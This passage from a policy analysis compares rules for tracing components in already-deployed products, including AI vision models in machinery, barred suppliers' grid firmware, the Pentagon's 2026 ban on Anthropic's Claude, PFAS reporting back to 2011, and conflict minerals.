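The amended AI Act treats an AI function as a safety component if it is meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. The press camera is a safety component because its purpose is to prevent injuries. A packaging machine's assistant that only helps operators clear a jam would normally fall outside the definition.

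Even so, most of the AI Act will not apply to the camera. The amendments moved the EU's Machinery Regulation to a part of the Act's annex covering products to which only a few of its articles apply directly. The Commission must instead write the high-risk requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the Act's rules on data, technical documentation, record-keeping and monitoring after sale, among others. The EU justified the move by citing the risk of overlapping rules and promised the same level of protection.

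Article 111 still formally applies to AI in machinery, but it only limits when the AI Act itself applies. The new requirements will be in a different law, so the first-unit rule may not protect later units of the camera. A camera of the same model that the manufacturer sells in September 2028 would probably have to meet the new requirements, unless the Commission provides a transition.

The Machinery Regulation also defines substantial modification more narrowly. An unplanned change counts only if it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and the machine then needs new guards, protective devices or structural measures. The Commission may add health and safety requirements, but the amendments don't empower it to change this definition.

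The table follows one camera that sends logs over the network of a private European factory. If the camera only sent a stop signal down a wire, it might not have the kind of data connection needed for the Cyber Resilience Act to apply.

| Year | Event | Consequence for this camera |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | The factory buys it | The manufacturer needs a safety file under the older machinery directive, but no component list |
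| 2022–2025 | Both new laws enter into force in 2024 | None yet |
| 2026 | Machinery moves within the AI Act, and reporting starts in September | The manufacturer must report exploited flaws it learns of |
| 2027 | The Machinery Regulation applies from January and the rest of the Cyber Resilience Act from December | None, though new units sold after that need an SBOM |
| 2028 | AI requirements for machinery apply by August | None, though new units will probably need documentation |
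| 2029 | The manufacturer patches a network flaw | Still exempt |
| 2030 | The AI Act's deadline for public authorities passes | None |
| 2031 | Ten years have passed since manufacture | The manufacturer may discard the safety file if this was the last unit it made |
| 2032 | The manufacturer retrains the model to recognise gloved hands | Probably still exempt |
| 2033 | No relevant change | The reporting duty continues |
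| 2034 | The manufacturer installs a different base model, which runs inside the camera | Possibly still exempt if security and safety risks don't rise |
| 2035 | No relevant change | The reporting duty continues |
| 2036 | The factory scraps it | The exemption no longer matters |

The manufacturer could therefore replace the camera's whole vision model in 2034 without having to document either model. Under the AI Act's own rules, the same swap would almost certainly have ended the exemption. But if the manufacturer sold the new model separately, as a paid upgrade, it might be placing a new safety component on the market, which would need its own documentation.

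The ten-year limit on keeping the safety file matters more than any of the newer dates, because accident investigators are most likely to want the file near the end of the camera's life, when its manufacturer may already have deleted it. The EU could help owners of old equipment, without making anyone reconstruct lost records, by requiring manufacturers to keep existing files until the end of the product's expected life.

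### Getting the information by contract

None of these rules would recover the training pictures that the camera's subcontractor never handed over. For future high-risk systems, the AI Act requires providers and their component suppliers to agree in writing on the information and help that the provider needs, and the 2026 amendments added fines for breaking this rule. But this requirement doesn't apply directly to machinery, and the Commission doesn't have to carry it over into the Machinery Regulation, so most makers of industrial equipment will have to negotiate for the information themselves.

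*AI Bills of Materials (AI-BOMs) and Model Provenance*, by the American law firm Foley, suggests contract terms for disclosing AI components. It describes an AI inspection tool that begins to miss defects after the vendor updates its model. The factory can't tell whether the cause is ordinary deterioration, corrupted data or tampering, because the contract doesn't require the vendor to document the model and its history. Foley recommends that contracts specify what an AI component list must contain, require a record of the model's origin, training and known limitations, and oblige the vendor to warn the buyer before a material change reaches production. It also recommends that the vendor guarantee the accuracy of its records and let the buyer audit them if errors contribute to a failure.

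A vendor that won't disclose some details can offer an independent security review, disclosure under stricter confidentiality, or escrow. In escrow, a neutral agent holds material and releases it if an agreed event occurs, such as the vendor's closure. If the press camera's contract had required the subcontractor to deposit its training pictures and settings in escrow, the manufacturer could have obtained them after the subcontractor closed. The pictures showed people at work, so the parties would also have needed to agree on who could see them and for how long.

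Foley also advises buyers to make vendors pass the same obligations on to their own suppliers. A contract binds only the companies that sign it, so the obligations stop at the first company that doesn't pass them on. If they must be passed on three times, and this happens in four cases out of five each time, the camera manufacturer gets a complete answer only about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). The publisher of a free base model usually signs nothing, so the subcontractor can only record the model's name, exact version and hash on the day it downloads it, which takes a few minutes.

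Manufacturers have much less leverage to change contracts they signed years ago. Addleshaw Goddard recommends reviewing supplier contracts before December 2027 to secure the vulnerability information and support that manufacturers will need, but a supplier that expects no further business can refuse. The best times to ask are during contract renewals, orders for spare parts and negotiations over a successor product. A manufacturer could offer a new order on condition that the supplier also documents the 2021 model, and pay for its engineers' time. If the supplier is likely to close soon, buying a copy of the records makes more sense than buying a promise to answer questions later.

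A record required by contract can also be false. Foley warns that a vendor's own attestation may not be enough for litigation or a forensic investigation. A camera manufacturer can check a supplier's claims about the weights against the delivered file, but it can't check a description of images it has never seen. It could ask for a sample of the images when it accepts the model, and test the model on conditions missing from the sample, such as gloved hands.

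## Finding barred suppliers' components in equipment already in use

Buyers who negotiate disclosure terms choose what to ask about, but when a government bars a supplier for security reasons, owners may have to find out whether equipment they installed years ago contains that supplier's components. American authorities have barred suppliers of grid equipment, car software, telecoms equipment and, in 2026, an AI model.

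### The order on grid equipment

On 26 August 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14421, which declares an emergency over foreign equipment in the bulk-power system, meaning power stations and high-voltage lines. The administration fears that such equipment gives a foreign government hidden access. *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (Federal Register, 2026) covers equipment including transformers, circuit breakers, inverters, batteries and industrial controllers.

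The order prohibits a new purchase, import, transfer or installation only if the Energy Secretary makes two findings. The first is that a company under the control or jurisdiction of a "Covered Foreign Entity" designed, developed, made or supplied the equipment or its critical components, software, firmware or remote-access services. Countries under an American arms embargo, such as China, count as covered, and the Secretary can add others. The second is that the transaction poses an undue or unacceptable risk to the grid, the economy or national security.

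After making these findings, the Secretary can also set conditions on the continued use, maintenance or updating of equipment that owners acquired before the order. Owners might have to identify or monitor the equipment. They might also have to isolate, disconnect, replace or remove it, but before ordering any of these four steps, the Secretary must consider reliability, safety, the supply of secure replacements and the continuity of essential service. An order to identify equipment requires no such review, so it would probably be the easiest to issue. The law firm Pillsbury describes existing equipment as "not fully grandfathered" and advises owners to start mapping what they have installed and to settle in their project documents who pays for replacements.

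The Energy Department has 120 days, until about 24 December 2026, to publish rules, which can name covered countries and companies and set up a licensing procedure. According to *Executive Order 14421* (McConnell, 2026), the order itself names no vendor, and the department has said that nothing is barred until the Secretary makes both findings.

They could also clarify whether the order covers equipment assembled in the United States with barred suppliers' components. The order defines "foreign-produced" equipment as equipment not manufactured, produced or assembled in the United States. It might therefore not cover a relay assembled in Ohio with a barred company's firmware, although that relay carries the same risk as one assembled abroad.

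Industry groups welcomed the ban's aim, but they object to restrictions based on geography instead of on what the equipment can do, according to Trabish (2026) in *Trump ban on foreign grid components sparks industry concern over cost, practicality*. They have a point about priorities, since an inverter that accepts commands over the internet is more dangerous than a capacitor with no software, whoever made them. But a utility would still have to know what is inside its inverters to rank them by capability.

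### Why a utility's records stop at the vendor

McConnell, who heads policy at the firmware-analysis company Finite State, gives the example of a protective relay, a device that cuts off a power line when it detects a fault. The relay has the latest patches and validly signed firmware, and its vendor has answered every question about ownership. The order could still cover the relay if a barred company wrote the firmware, and most utilities' records name only the vendor on the purchase order.

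The grid's existing security rules gave utilities little reason to look further. The mandatory supply-chain standard, CIP-013, requires a utility to check that firmware came from the stated vendor and wasn't altered on the way, but not to find out who owns the manufacturer. Genuine firmware from a barred company passes that check. The industry's standard questionnaire has 219 questions, but suppliers answer for themselves, so a barred company's subsidiary that sells through an American reseller can answer truthfully without raising suspicion.

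Smaller sites are likely to have the worst records, because the order covers transmission lines from 69 kilovolts, while most of the mandatory security standards start at 100. Software component lists (SBOMs) are scarce too. McConnell cites a 2023 analysis of an industry database that had collected SBOMs from only 224 suppliers after several years. An Energy Department programme analyses firmware, but only with manufacturers' consent, and it covers only tens of components a year.

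Finite State would profit from a rush to analyse firmware, which is a reason to treat McConnell's urgency with some caution. But manufacturers describe a similar difficulty. Walton (2026), in *Trump declares emergency, moves to block some foreign-made equipment from grid*, reports that they want clearer rules for software and digital products because it may be hard to tell which country these come from.

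Even a complete software bill of materials (SBOM) would list the producer of each component but not the producer's owner, and a company can change hands after the list is written. A utility would therefore have to look up who owns each producer and repeat the search from time to time. For a relay whose vendor has closed, it would first have to identify the producers from the firmware itself, which is prone to error.

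### Why carmakers no longer have to file component lists

The Commerce Department's January 2025 rule on connected vehicles bars carmakers from selling new passenger cars in the United States that contain certain technology from companies linked to China or Russia. It covers the systems that connect a car to outside networks and the software for automated driving. The software ban starts with model year 2027 and the hardware ban with model year 2030, so owners don't have to search the cars they already drive.

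In September 2024, the department proposed that companies submit software and hardware component lists with their yearly declarations of compliance. Companies objected that the lists would expose confidential designs, that suppliers several steps up the supply chain might refuse to provide the details, and that the industry had no common format for such lists. The final rule dropped the requirement. A company instead certifies that it has investigated its supply chain, and it keeps the supporting records for ten years in case the department asks for them. It can use component lists or other documents as evidence.

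Because the department doesn't have the lists on file, it would have to ask each company to investigate again when it wants to add a supplier to the ban. The lists would have let it quickly search every carmaker's products for the new name. The department accepted this disadvantage so that companies could comply sooner and with less risk to their secrets.

The rule lets covered software that existed before 17 March 2026 stay in new cars as long as no company under Chinese or Russian control maintains or alters it after that date. This exemption depends on who changes the software, whereas the European rules depend on what the change does. A carmaker can keep a Chinese supplier's code for years if its own engineers take over the maintenance. This may be difficult because they didn't write the code, and a carmaker that can't get the source code may leave flaws unrepaired.

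The vehicle rule also leaves out most open-source software, and firmware whose main purpose is to control hardware. McConnell points out that Executive Order 14421 borrows the rule's wording on ownership but not its exemptions for firmware and older software. A barred company's 2019 firmware could therefore be allowed in a car but not in a substation.

### Searching for Huawei under section 889

Section 889 of a 2018 defence law forced companies to search equipment they were already using. It names two Chinese makers of telecoms equipment, Huawei and ZTE, and three suppliers of video and radio equipment, Hikvision, Dahua and Hytera. Since August 2019, federal agencies have been barred from buying systems that rely on these companies' equipment as a substantial or essential component. Since August 2020, they have also been barred from contracting with a company that uses such systems, even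 if it uses them only for work unrelated to the government.

A firm that sold accounting services to an agency therefore had to check the security cameras in its car park, the routers in its branch offices and the telecoms services it paid for. In the interim rule of July 2020, the government estimated that the second stage would cost about $12 billion in the first year and more than $2 billion in each later year. The estimate covered learning the rule, finding and replacing equipment, training staff and making the required statements to the government, so it is not the cost of the search alone.

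The government limited the burden on contractors by defining how hard they had to look for barred equipment. A contractor must make a "reasonable inquiry" into information it already has about who made its equipment, but it doesn't need an internal or outside audit. If it discovers barred equipment while working on a contract, it must report this within one business day.

Under this standard, "no" means that nothing in the contractor's files points to a barred supplier. Hikvision and Dahua also made cameras that other companies sold under their own brands, so a contractor with an invoice for one of these could answer "no" in good faith, much as a hospital could have overlooked the relabelled Contec monitors. A stricter standard would have found more cameras, but small contractors would have had to open devices or hire specialists to meet it.

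### Asking about one supplier instead of everything

A vendor can answer a question about one supplier more easily than a demand for a full list, and the answer reveals much less. The vendor can say that a relay contains nothing from a barred company without naming the companies whose parts it does contain. The trade-secret objections that xAI raised in California are therefore much weaker against such a question.

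Reliably confirming that equipment contains nothing from a barred supplier takes nearly as much work as listing all its components. Finding one barred part is enough to show that the supplier is present, but ruling the supplier out requires checking every part. Suppose a utility has 1,000 devices, 50 of which contain a barred company's firmware, and its vendors' replies reveal 25 of them. The utility certifies the other 975 as clean. The certificate is correct for 97% of those devices, but half of the devices with barred firmware are still in service. A regulator who samples a few certified devices would probably find nothing wrong.

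A contractor that recorded only "no Huawei" in 2020 has to check its equipment again when the government bars another supplier. If its staff had written down who made each device, the second search would take hours. Recording this takes little extra effort during the first check, so a government that expects to bar more suppliers should ask for it from the start.

Owners also have more reason to avoid finding barred components than to avoid listing components in general, because a list has no immediate consequences, while finding a barred component can mean replacing equipment or losing a contract. A company that needs to check only its own files has little reason to improve them. Legislators can reduce this problem by giving owners who report barred equipment several years to replace it, and less time to those whose barred equipment an inspector finds. The grid order allows phased compliance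 but doesn't link it to voluntary reporting.

The rule needs to accept "unknown" as well as "yes" and "no", because some owners can't tell whether their equipment contains a barred supplier's component. If a government barred the publisher of a base model, for example, the maker of the 2021 press camera would have to answer "unknown" unless technical tests could identify the camera's base model.

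### The Pentagon's order on Claude

In 2026 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, applied this kind of ban to Claude, a general-purpose AI model made by the American company Anthropic. US defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and contractors had built it into their products. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans.

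On 27 February 2026 President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. In early March the Defense Department formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two separate laws. O'Brien and Toropin (2026) called the move unprecedented in *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’*.

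The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out both sides' positions. The department argued that AI models are easy to manipulate and that it could not trust a company that wanted limits on military use and had criticised the department in the press. It first warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation, and later that a new version could arrive already sabotaged. Anthropic answered that it cannot access, change or shut down a model once the department has installed it. It said Claude was not safe for the two uses it refused, and offered to help the department move to another supplier.

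### What contractors had to find

In a memorandum of early March, the department's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks. Contractors had to confirm in writing by the same deadline that they had complied. The memorandum ruled out waivers. Only the chief information officer could grant a temporary exemption, and only to an office with a plan to manage the risk and no workable alternative. In April, TechNet and three other trade groups told the federal appeals court in Washington, in their *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), that contracting officers were pressing companies to start complying within days or weeks.

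The trade groups summed up the question companies faced as "is Claude touching, in any way, anything we do to perform this contract?" A contractor might have sold the department a product that ran Claude, but it might also have used Claude to write code, test a product's security or find flaws in it. The two laws, sections 3252 and 4713, treat these uses differently. The table compares what government lawyers told the California court about section 3252 with the trade groups' reading of section 4713. The lawyers' statements come from *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, on the law firm Wiley's blog.

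| Use of Claude | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is a formal subcontractor on a national security system | Barred | Barred |
| A contractor writes software for such a system with Claude, under a general licence | Allowed | Barred if it is part of performing the contract |
| Old code that Claude helped to write is still in the product | Probably allowed | Unclear |
| A contractor uses Claude only for commercial customers | Allowed | Outside the contract, so probably allowed |

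Under section 3252, a contractor could have answered most of the question by checking its list of subcontractors. Section 4713 covers "embedded or incidental" information technology, and the contract clause that applies it covers anything a company uses to do the work. Hegseth's announcement went further than either law, and the trade groups said their members didn't know whether a ban on all business with Anthropic was still coming. For example, they couldn't tell whether a cloud company that offered Claude alongside dozens of other models would have to drop it.

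### How they searched

Government offices had the simplest task because their staff mostly used Claude as an online service. The Department of Homeland Security ordered firewall blocks, and the agency that runs shared government services suspended all Anthropic models on its platform. Neither step required an inventory, and an office that blocks a service soon learns from complaints who depended on it.

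Contractors had to go through their products and contracts one by one. According to the California court, defence contractors began assessing how much they relied on Anthropic, and many looked for ways to end that reliance. More than 100 business customers asked Anthropic what the orders meant for them. One partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model for its work with the FDA, which is not a defence agency. The trade groups said replacing Claude would in some cases take at least six months of development. They gave no total cost or number of affected contracts, and their members had an interest in stressing the burden.

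A contractor can find its current use of Claude from invoices, user accounts and network logs. Past use is much harder to trace. The trade groups wrote that companies often can't tell whether Claude helped to write a given line of code, and that such code "cannot be cleanly extracted". An SBOM or AI component list wouldn't help, because it describes what is in a product, not the tools programmers used to make it. Only a note that a programmer made at the time would show whether Claude was used, and few companies had a reason to require one before March 2026.

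Many companies can't honestly sign a certificate that covers past code. The department could have asked contractors to certify that they no longer use Claude and to state separately what they know about older code. This would also fit the department's statement to the court that its main worry was a sabotaged new version. If Claude wrote a function in 2025 and the contractor has since reviewed and tested it, no later version of Claude can change it. Flaws planted in 2025 would be a separate concern, but staff would find those by examining the code, whoever wrote it.

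### What the courts decided

Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts and has so far won one case and lost the other. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's orders in March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements and had denied it a fair chance to respond. She also found that the section 3252 designation went beyond what that law allows. The department remains free to choose another AI supplier.

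The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, heard the challenge to section 4713. In April it refused to suspend the designation, comparing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with judges managing how the military obtains AI during a conflict, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026; Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had enough grounds to see a national-security risk in continuing to build Claude into its systems (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

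The surviving designation requires the wider search. In October, Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* that Anthropic had asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that they probably would, because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the department has gone ahead with the removal. In September, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that it was close to finishing this for classified work.

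Contractors have to plan without knowing which version of the rule will last. CCIA, one of the trade groups behind the April brief, complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what can count as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome advise companies to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products. Stopping would give a contractor a simple answer about its current work, but the contractor would lose a tool it may still lawfully use for other customers. Stopping also would not show which parts of its existing products Claude had helped to write.

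## Tracing PFAS chemicals and conflict minerals through past supply chains

A defence contractor searching for Claude had to examine about two years of its own work. Two older American rules make companies trace the ingredients of physical products, sometimes over a much longer period. One covers PFAS, a family of long-lasting industrial chemicals, in goods made or imported since 2011. The other covers four metals that may have come from war zones in central Africa, and companies have filed reports on them since 2014.

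### A chemical report reaching back to 2011

Manufacturers have used PFAS, short for per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances, since the 1940s in products such as cookware, carpets, cables and firefighting foam. Many PFAS barely break down in the environment, and evidence links some of them to health problems. In December 2019 Congress amended the Toxic Substances Control Act, the main federal law on industrial chemicals, to require the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to collect reports from everyone who had manufactured a PFAS since 1 January 2011.

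For each year from 2011 to 2022, EPA's *Toxic Substances Control Act Reporting and Recordkeeping Requirements* (2023) makes PFAS manufacturers report each chemical's identity, uses, quantities, byproducts and disposal, and the number of workers exposed. They must also submit any information they have on health or environmental effects. The law counts importing as manufacturing, and EPA applied the rule to finished goods, so a retailer that imported coffee machines with a PFAS seal counts as a PFAS manufacturer even though it never handled the chemical. Companies that only used PFAS they bought within the United States don't have to report.

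The 2023 rule had no minimum quantity and no exemption for small companies. It defined PFAS by chemical structure, and EPA knew of at least 1,462 substances that fit. Importers were poorly prepared to answer because EPA's regular survey of chemical production exempts imported goods, so it had given them no reason to keep such records.

### How hard a company has to look

Companies must report what is "known to or reasonably ascertainable by" them, which means everything in their possession or control, plus whatever a reasonable person in a similar position would be expected to have or know. EPA expects a company to ask people throughout its organisation, not just managers, and to phone or email suppliers if necessary. Companies don't have to test products or send new surveys to customers.

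A company without measurements should estimate if it has any basis for doing so, and many fields accept a range or a rounded figure. If it can't estimate, it may enter "not known or reasonably ascertainable", except for production volumes. EPA gives the example of a record that the company no longer has because the required retention period has passed. The company can't claim this answer as confidential, so it can't use trade secrecy to hide the gaps in its report.

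This standard is stricter than the one for finding Huawei equipment, which required contractors to check only information they already had. It is looser than the EU's clause on gaps in training-data summaries, which requires a written justification for each gap.

Many companies asked for a shorter look-back period of three or five years because their foreign suppliers changed often, especially for products that were only briefly in fashion. EPA replied that Congress had fixed the starting date. The effort standard partly makes up for the long period, since a company can reasonably find less about 2011 than about 2021. It is also fairer than a cut-off date, because a company that kept its 2011 records still has to use them.

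An importer that finds no sign of PFAS files nothing, and the rule doesn't require it to keep evidence of its search. EPA therefore can't distinguish an importer that asked all its suppliers from one that asked none. A one-page declaration of which files the importer searched and which suppliers it contacted would let EPA see the difference, but EPA would have to process many more filings.

EPA exempted from PFAS reporting companies that import municipal waste for disposal. Nobody had labelled the PFAS in this waste and no standard tests for it existed, so the companies would have had nothing to report.

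### When the supplier doesn't answer

Some suppliers know which PFAS they sold but keep the recipe secret. EPA created the joint submission for these cases. The importer of a chemical or mixture reports what it knows and uses EPA's reporting tool to send its supplier a request. The supplier then gives the chemical's identity directly to EPA without revealing it to the importer. A supplier that doesn't know the identity can pass the request to its own supplier. The tool also records the importer's attempts, so the importer can prove it asked.

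EPA didn't extend joint submissions to importers of finished goods, but it lets them use a shorter form and report the weight or number of the goods rather than the amount of PFAS in them. EPA preferred this to receiving many "not known" answers about the chemical. The number of coffee machines imported, for example, helps to locate a chemical but is a poor guide to exposure, because a machine with one gram of PFAS counts the same as one with a hundred.

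The table lists what EPA accepts in place of a full answer, with a possible equivalent for the 2021 press camera's vision model.

| Problem | What EPA accepts | Equivalent for the camera |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier of a chemical keeps its identity secret | The supplier tells EPA directly | A model's developer names the base model to the regulator only |
| The supplier has closed and has no successor | "Not known", plus any details the importer has, such as a trade name | "Unknown", plus "a public model" from the delivery note |
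| The importer knows that a product contains PFAS, but not which one | A generic name that includes "fluor" | "An image-recognition model" |
| Nobody recorded how much PFAS a finished product contains | The number or weight of the products | The number of cameras with the model |
| Nobody measured a quantity | An estimate or a range | A range for the number of training images |

Joint submissions would suit AI components well. Like the confidential master files that FDA is considering, they would let the regulator learn which base model a product contains and warn the product's maker if the model proved faulty. But the supplier has to cooperate, and a foreign supplier that no longer sells to the importer has little reason to.

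### A cost estimate that grew 78-fold

In 2021 EPA estimated that the PFAS rule would cost industry $10.8 million. By 2023 its estimate was $843 million and 11.6 million hours, mainly because EPA had at first lacked the data to count importers of finished goods. It later estimated that about 130,000 small businesses might be importing products containing PFAS. Even if those businesses accounted for all the hours, they would average just under 90 each. The hours include learning the rule and working out whether it applies, which an importer has to do even if it has nothing to report.

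EPA itself expected to spend only $1.6 million. Commenters had warned that its draft estimate left out the cost of expanding its online reporting system, and the system later delayed the rule. According to *Senate blocks move to scrap new PFAS reporting deadline* (Borst, 2026), Congress allocated $17 million in 2025 to update the system.

PFAS reporting was due to begin in November 2024. EPA moved the start to July 2025 and then to April 2026, both times because the software wasn't ready. EPA's *Modification to the Start of the Submission Period* (2026) postponed it a third time, to 31 January 2027 at the latest. EPA said it needed time to consider comments on a plan to narrow the rule. In August 2026 the Senate voted 50 to 48 against a resolution to undo this delay.

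EPA's November 2025 proposal would exempt imported finished goods, chemicals made for research, impurities, certain byproducts and intermediates, and PFAS at concentrations of 0.1% or less. A coalition of chemical companies had petitioned for similar exemptions that May but withdrew the petition two weeks later, according to National Law Review's *EPA Submits Proposed Rule Revising TSCA Section 8(a)(7) PFAS to OMB* (2025). EPA argued that the exemptions would focus the requirement on companies likely to have relevant information and spare others "disproportionately burdensome reporting", according to JD Supra's *EPA Proposes to Narrow Scope of TSCA*. The proposal would also cut the reporting window from six months to three, according to Venable's *EPA Proposes Major Changes to TSCA* (2025).

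Exempting finished goods would probably remove most of the cost, judging by how much EPA's estimate rose when it counted their importers. But EPA would lose information about products that people keep at home for years. In 2023 it refused this exemption because the exemption would perpetuate gaps in the agency's knowledge. EPA could instead keep the short form for the goods that matter most, such as cookware and children's products.

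The law firm Alston & Bird (2025) reported that EPA might also work with Congress to shorten the look-back period, because industry says that even data from 2022 may not reflect current products. That is a good objection if the purpose is to describe what is on sale now, but it is much weaker for products still in use or for chemicals that stay in soil and water after the products are gone.

*What Is Happening with EPA's TSCA Section 8(a)(7) PFAS Reporting Rule?* (Bergeson, 2026) was still discussing "potential next steps" on 20 November 2026. Under the April rule, companies must start reporting on 31 January 2027, but EPA has said it expects to remove this date when it finishes revising the rule. The first reports will therefore arrive more than seven years after Congress asked for them and will go back 16 years.

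The delays gave companies more time to search, but records could also be lost in the meantime. The rule requires companies to keep the records behind their reports for five years, but only starting when the reporting period ends. An importer that routinely deleted its 2015 purchase files in 2025 may be able to answer "not known" in 2027. A law on AI components could avoid this by requiring manufacturers to keep existing records from the day it passes, even if the forms and software take years to build.

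### Tracing metals to the mine

Armed groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and neighbouring countries have financed themselves by selling or taxing tin, tungsten, tantalum and gold. Congress responded in 2010 by requiring companies listed on American stock markets to report where the metals in their products came from, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) issued the rule in 2012. A company first makes a "reasonable country-of-origin inquiry". If the metals may have come from the region, it usually has to carry out due diligence, which means investigating their source and the companies that handled them.

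The SEC predicted that its conflict minerals rule would cost companies $3 billion to $4 billion initially and $207 million to $609 million a year after that. Researchers at Tulane University surveyed companies after the first filings and estimated that they had spent about $709 million and six million hours. Much of the difference comes from the number of companies. The SEC expected the rule to affect about 6,000, but only 1,321 filed in 2014, according to Kavanagh's *Some US companies not filing conflict-mineral reports, GAO says*.

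The predicted initial cost was about $500,000 to $670,000 per company, and the measured cost was about $540,000. The comparison is rough because the two totals may not count suppliers' costs in the same way. Still, it suggests that the SEC's estimate of how many companies would file was further off than its estimate of the work each would do. The SEC predicted too many companies, whereas EPA counted too few because it left out importers.

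The spending produced few definite answers. GAO's *Conflict Minerals*, published in October 2024, estimates that 62% of the companies that did due diligence for their 2023 filings could not determine the source of their metals. The figure was 67% in 2015, 44% in 2020 and 53% in 2022. GAO gives a margin of error of up to ten percentage points for the filings up to 2022, so some of the variation may be chance, but there has been no lasting improvement. For 2015, GAO (2016) also found that about 97% could not tell whether their metals had financed armed groups, which was what Congress most wanted to know.

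A phone maker rarely buys metal from a mine. It buys circuit boards from a company that buys solder from another, which buys tin from a smelter. Companies send questionnaires up this chain, and industry programmes audit the smelters. One good audit can establish the metal's origin for every company that uses it. Records are less reliable between the mine and the smelter, and more questionnaires don't solve this, because traders can mix smuggled ore or gold with legal supplies and provide paperwork that covers all of it.

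### What the SEC accepted instead

At first, the SEC let companies describe their products as "DRC conflict undeterminable", for two years if they were large and four if they were small. In 2014 the federal appeals court in Washington held that making companies say their products had not been found "conflict free" violated the First Amendment. xAI's argument is similar. In 2017 the SEC's staff said they would not recommend action against companies that left out the due diligence part of the report.

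That relief remains in effect for certain due diligence provisions, according to Skadden's *Conflict Minerals Disclosures Due June 1, 2026* (2026), although companies must still make a good-faith effort to find the country of origin. Kavanagh adds that a company that discovers its purchases supported the conflict only has to report this and faces no penalty. A company that fails to find out therefore loses almost nothing and avoids the damage to its reputation that reporting such a discovery can cause.

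GAO also concluded that the rule had not improved peace and security in the Congo, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Conflict Minerals Requirements Haven't Improved Peace in DRC, Report Says*. This is weak evidence about whether AI component lists would work, because finding a faulty model is a much more modest aim than ending a war. The share of companies that couldn't trace their metals is more relevant, since an AI component list also depends on answers from suppliers several steps away.

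### What carries over to AI components

Closed suppliers and lost records cause the same problems for AI disclosure as for chemical disclosure, and EPA's substitutes could be copied almost unchanged. The main difference is that a chemical remains in the product. An importer that lost its 2019 files can have a laboratory test a surviving coffee machine for particular PFAS and measure them. EPA doesn't require this, but an importer that answers "not known" could often find out if it paid for a test. Testing can't show how many workers handled the chemical in 2013 or where the waste went, because those facts can be known only if someone recorded them.

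A camera contains its model's weights but not the training pictures, and tests for whether a model learned from particular data are usually inconclusive. In this respect, training data resemble conflict minerals more than PFAS. A test can show that solder contains tin, but it generally can't show which mines the tin came from once a smelter has mixed their ore.

AI components are easier to trace than PFAS or conflict minerals in one respect, because digital copies are identical. Two batches of a chemical mixture can differ, so a test of one may not apply to the other. If one manufacturer works out which base model its subcontractor used, every company whose file has the same hash can use that answer. A regulator could publish such matches. Many supply chains also pass through the publishers of popular base models, as they do through smelters, so documenting each base model once would help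 everyone who built on it. That documentation would not cover the subcontractor's own pictures of hands, which never passed through such a central point.

A rule for AI components would also need to specify when a company can stop looking. For example, a hypothetical manufacturer wants to name the base model in each of its 100 older products.

| Step | Hours | Base models identified | Hours per answer |
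|---|---|---|---|
| Search its own files | 100 | 40 | 2.5 |
| Write to direct suppliers | 60 | 15 | 4 |
| Track down the suppliers' suppliers | 150 | 3 | 50 |

The last step takes almost half the time and produces three answers. Commenters on the PFAS rule asked EPA to let companies stop at their direct suppliers, but EPA set no such limit. A rule for AI components would work better if it required only the first two steps and had the direct supplier forward the request through the regulator's tool, as EPA's joint submissions allow. The manufacturer would then enter "unknown" for the remaining products, with the date it asked and the reason it got no answer.

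## Identifying a base model the vendor has not named

When a supplier won't name a product's base model, outsiders can sometimes work it out from the product. On 19 March 2026 Cursor, an American company that makes an AI code editor, released the coding model Composer 2 without naming its base model. By the next day it was publicly known that Cursor had started from Kimi K2.5, a model the Beijing company Moonshot AI publishes for others to build on.

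eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that users spotted references to Kimi and pressed Cursor to explain them. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) instead credits Moonshot's employees, who examined the model themselves. Moonshot confirmed the link on 20 March in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces. It added that Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through the hosting company Fireworks AI under an authorised commercial partnership. Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss" and promised to fix it for the next model. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names Kimi K2.5 and explains that the company chose it after testing how well candidate models knew code and how efficiently they ran.

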